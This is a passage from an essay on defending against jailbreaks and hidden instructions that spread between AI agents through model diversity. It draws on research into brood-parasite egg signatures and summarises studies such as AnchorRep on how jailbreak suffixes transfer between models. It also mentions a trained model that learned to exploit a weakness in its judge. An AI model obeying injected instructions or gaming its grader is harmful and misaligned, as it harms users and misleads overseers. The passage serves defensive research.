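A hidden instruction that passes between agents spreads by the same arithmetic as an infection. Suppose each agent that obeys the instruction passes it to four others, and it works half the time on agents running the same model and never on any other. If every agent runs that model, each compromised agent compromises two more on average, and the number of newly compromised agents doubles at each step until few uncompromised agents are left. If only a third of the agents run it, the average falls to 4 × ⅓ × ½, or about 0.67. An outbreak that starts with one agent then reaches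 about three in total before dying out.

Variety can therefore protect a network without making any single agent harder to fool, but this depends on the exploit failing on the other models. If the instruction worked on them even a quarter of the time, each compromised agent would compromise 1.33 others, and the outbreak would grow again.

Failures can also spread through training. In Zhao and colleagues' failed run, the trained model learned to habitually exploit a weakness in the judge. Nobody had designed the exploit, and the model found it because the judge rewarded it.

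### Eggs as signatures

Some birds have evolved variety as a defence. The cuckoo finch, a small African brood parasite, lays in the nests of several kinds of warbler, which puncture and throw out eggs that look wrong. A parasite can evolve eggs that match a host's average egg. Hosts can respond by becoming better at spotting differences, or by evolving eggs that vary so much between females that copying the average no longer helps. Biologists call these individual patterns *signatures*, because each female's eggs look much alike but differ from those of other females.

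*How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2011) compared the two defences in warblers in Zambia. The researchers put one warbler's egg in another's nest, recorded which eggs the owners rejected, and used the results to predict how often they would reject real cuckoo finch eggs laid at random. The tawny-flanked prinia had the most varied eggs but was the least sensitive to differences, while the red-faced cisticola had the least varied eggs and was the most sensitive. The predicted rejection rates were almost the same, at 49% for the prinia and 52% for the cisticola.

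The close match is partly luck, because the cisticola figure comes from only seven cuckoo finch eggs, and measured differences in appearance explained only about a quarter of the variation in egg rejection in either species. Later work on prinias found a rejection rate closer to 65%. Still, the two species clearly rely on different mixtures of the same defences.

Each defence has a drawback. A sensitive host is more likely to throw out its own odd eggs, and varied eggs may be less well camouflaged. Spottiswoode and Stevens mention that village weavers' eggs became less varied after people introduced the birds to places without their usual cuckoo.

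Some hosts seem to have reduced the first problem. The zitting cisticola's eggs fall into distinct types instead of varying smoothly. They are blue or white, with large or small markings that are pale or dark, and six of the eight combinations occur. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (Dixit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that these birds rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs of a different type and accepted 35 of 38 of the same type. The team estimated that cisticolas accept about 15% of cuckoo finch eggs, compared with 35% for prinias. The cisticolas also threw out one of their own eggs in only one of 90 experiments. A bird that only needs to check an egg's type can be strict about foreign eggs while tolerating small flaws in its own.

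Signatures can make even a nearly perfect copy detectable. African cuckoos lay in the nests of fork-tailed drongos, and their eggs match the drongos' range of colours and patterns so closely that researchers sometimes failed to spot one until it hatched. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) predicted that drongos would still reject 93.7% of cuckoo eggs laid at random, because a cuckoo egg that looks like some drongo's egg rarely looks like the eggs of the drongo whose nest it is in.

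### Why it helps to be rare

The value of an egg type depends on how common it is. The ashy-throated parrotbill of south-western China lays plain eggs that are white, blue or, very rarely, pale blue. In *Coevolution in Action* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2010), parrotbills accepted 30 of 33 real parrotbill eggs of their own colour and only 3 of 31 of the opposite colour. If a share w of nests hold white eggs, a cuckoo that lays white eggs at random will have them accepted at a rate of about

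0.91w + 0.10(1 − w)

A white-laying cuckoo would succeed 83% of the time when nine nests in ten hold white eggs, 50% when half do, and 18% when one in ten does. While white is common, white-laying cuckoos do well and parrotbills with blue eggs lose few broods. Blue eggs then spread, so white-laying cuckoos become less successful and blue-laying ones eventually gain the advantage. This is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type does better the rarer it is, and it can keep several types in a population indefinitely. By the same formula, a parasite facing six equally common types would succeed only about 23% of the time. *Are Cuckoos Maximizing Egg Mimicry by Selecting Host Individuals* notes that parasites do worst when the host's egg types are about equally common.

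Cuckoos have adapted, however, and now lay eggs of all three colours in parrotbill nests. Of the 24 cuckoo eggs that Yang and colleagues found, 19 matched the colour of the host's eggs. Cuckoos may choose matching nests, or the parrotbills may have removed some mismatched eggs before anyone saw them. Laying pale-blue eggs, the rarest colour, did not keep parrotbills safe either. Cuckoos had parasitised two of the eight pale-blue nests, compared with about 4% of the others. Two nests are weak evidence, but rarity protects a host only while few parasites match it.

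Hosts that diversify can also become vulnerable to other parasites. *Does coevolution with a shared parasite drive hosts to partition their defences* points out that if one species' eggs come to resemble another's, cuckoos that specialise in the second species may be able to parasitise the first. The defence may also need constant renewal. *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* compares prinia and cuckoo finch eggs from 1970 to 2020 and finds that the parasite's eggs have evolved rapidly but are still imperfect copies.

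Applying this to AI requires care for two reasons. First, a female cuckoo lays one type of egg all her life, whereas an attacker can keep a different exploit for every model and try each in turn. Second, variety protects only against attacks that depend on the trait that varies. A host's egg colour makes no difference once a cuckoo has hatched, because hosts feed the chick whether their own eggs are white or blue. Models may likewise differ in style, size and general knowledge but still share the rule that an exploit uses.

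### Networks trained to differ

Researchers have tried to build variety into groups of models so that an attack on one member would have little effect on the others. In 2019, Pang and colleagues trained image classifiers to differ in how they ranked the wrong answers, and Kariyappa and Qureshi trained classifiers whose gradients pointed in different directions. The next year, Tramèr and colleagues designed attacks specifically for the Pang group's classifiers and removed most of their apparent protection.

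The linear scorers described earlier show why variety of this kind has limits. Suppose an attacker must move a scorer's total by 1 to change its answer. If several scorers all point the same way, a change of size 1 fools them all. If k scorers point at right angles to each other, an exploit developed on one will not transfer. But an attacker who knows all k arrows can move a little along each, and the total distance needed to fool every scorer is

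√k

Three scorers therefore require a change only 1.7 times as large, and 100 scorers require one ten times as large. Variety of this kind protects well against an attacker who knows only one member of the group, but much less well against one who knows all of them.

### AnchorRep

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to jailbreaks. It adds a small set of trainable weights to an existing language model. Training makes the model's representations of harmful requests less similar to those of a second, unchanged model, called the anchor. It also pushes the model towards refusing harmful requests, while keeping its handling of harmless ones close to the original. The method needs only 30 harmful requests and no examples of attacks.

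The researchers first measured how well jailbreak suffixes transfer among about 20 small open models. In this part of their results, each figure is the percentage of 100 requests that succeeded:

| Developed on | Tried on Zephyr | Hermes-2 | NeuralChat | Llama 2 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 65 | 11 | 70 | 0 | 7 |
| Hermes-2 | 58 | 9 | 75 | 0 | 3 |
| NeuralChat | 56 | 13 | 81 | 0 | 7 |
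| Llama 2 | 67 | 14 | 72 | 23 | 8 |
| Qwen | 67 | 8 | 69 | 0 | 54 |

Transfer is uneven. Suffixes from Hermes-2 worked on Zephyr 58% of the time, but suffixes from Zephyr worked on Hermes-2 only 11% of the time. Most of this difference comes from how weak each target is. Suffixes rarely work on Hermes-2, even those developed on it, while almost any suffix works on NeuralChat. Zephyr, Hermes-2 and NeuralChat all belong to the Mistral family, yet suffixes from Llama 2 worked on Zephyr slightly better than Zephyr's own did. Without the success rate for plain requests, it is hard to say how much the suffixes contributed against the weakest models.

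The results for Llama 2 and Qwen are the best evidence that variety offers protection. Suffixes developed on these two models worked on them fairly often, but suffixes developed on the other models in the table hardly ever did.

Wertheizer and colleagues then applied AnchorRep to five models and tried about 2,000 suffixes on each. People checked the results by hand:

| Model | Attacks that worked before | After | Change in refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful | Change in score on a knowledge test |
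|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 36.0% | 1.1% | +4.1 points | −1.5 points |
| Vicuna | 2.9% | 0.0% | +6.1 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 | 1.5% | 0.4% | −7.7 | −0.4 |
| Phi-3 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 1.1% | 1.0% | +6.2 | −0.1 |

Only Mistral had much room to improve. Transfer to it fell from 36% to 1.1%, with modest harm to ordinary use. Three older defences also cut transfer to Mistral to 2% or less, but they did more harm. One of them, Circuit Breakers, made 22% of Mistral's replies to harmless requests unreadable, and 77% of Llama 3's.

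The added difference between models probably isn't what stopped the attacks. When the researchers trained Mistral without the push away from the anchor, transfer still fell to zero, so the rest of the training can block the suffixes on its own. But the model's refusals of harmless requests rose by 32 points. The increase was 76 points with a small push, 4 with the chosen strength, and 49 with a stronger push. The push therefore seems to help the model stay useful, but only within a narrow range.

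The evidence that similarity causes transfer is also mixed. Within a family, models with more similar representations shared more weaknesses. Between families, the relationship reversed on all four measures of similarity. The researchers also chose anchors from other families, so the method does not work by separating a model from its closest relatives.

The defence is weaker when attackers can work on the defended model directly. It lowered their success rate in 21 of 25 combinations of model and attack, but one method that rephrases requests still worked 42% of the time on Llama 3, down from 50% without the defence. Attacks on the internal numbers of the two largest models still succeeded between 40% and 88% of the time.

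### Several vendors or one strong model?

Buying models from several companies gives some variety, but a buyer can't tell how much from the names, since the products may share a base model or a learned rule. The most useful measure would be how often the models fail together on attacks developed against each one.

Quality can matter more than variety. If three models are each fooled by 30% of attacks, independently of one another, 2.7% of attacks will fool all three. A single model fooled by only 1% does better, and to match it, each of the three would have to be fooled by less than about 22%. The tests of fixed attacks showed gaps of about this size between Claude Fable 5.1 and most other developers' models.

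The effect of variety also depends on how the models are connected. If every model must approve an action, adding a weak one can't let more attacks through, though it may block more legitimate work. If each model serves different customers, adding a weak one gives attackers an easier way in. Suppose three models each have an independent 5% chance of being vulnerable to a new exploit. The chance that at least one is vulnerable is about 14%, but the chance that all three are is only 0.0125%. The average number of customers affected is the same as with a single model. Variety therefore makes small failures more frequent and total failure much rarer, which helps a payment system that must never stop completely but hurts a system where a single leak is a disaster.

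One strong model's defence may not last, as KataGo's developers found when new attackers got past each repair. A buyer can keep the strong model and add a checker of a different kind, such as a program with fixed rules, but this checker can be less accurate. On a public test of judges that Zhao and colleagues used, a program that compares mathematical answers by fixed rules was right 67% of the time, while GPT-o1 was right 96%. The program would be a poor replacement for the language model, but there is no obvious reason it would accept a blank space as the answer to a sum.

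Wertheizer and colleagues combined the two kinds of checker to score their experiments. Four language models trained to recognise harmful replies wrongly flagged between 13% and 71% of garbled ones. Applying simple tests for repetition and gibberish first removed all of these errors, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had used the same gibberish detector to choose the garbled examples. The tests also introduced new errors. With one of the language models, the share of genuine refusals wrongly flagged as harmful rose from 2.5% to 13.5%.
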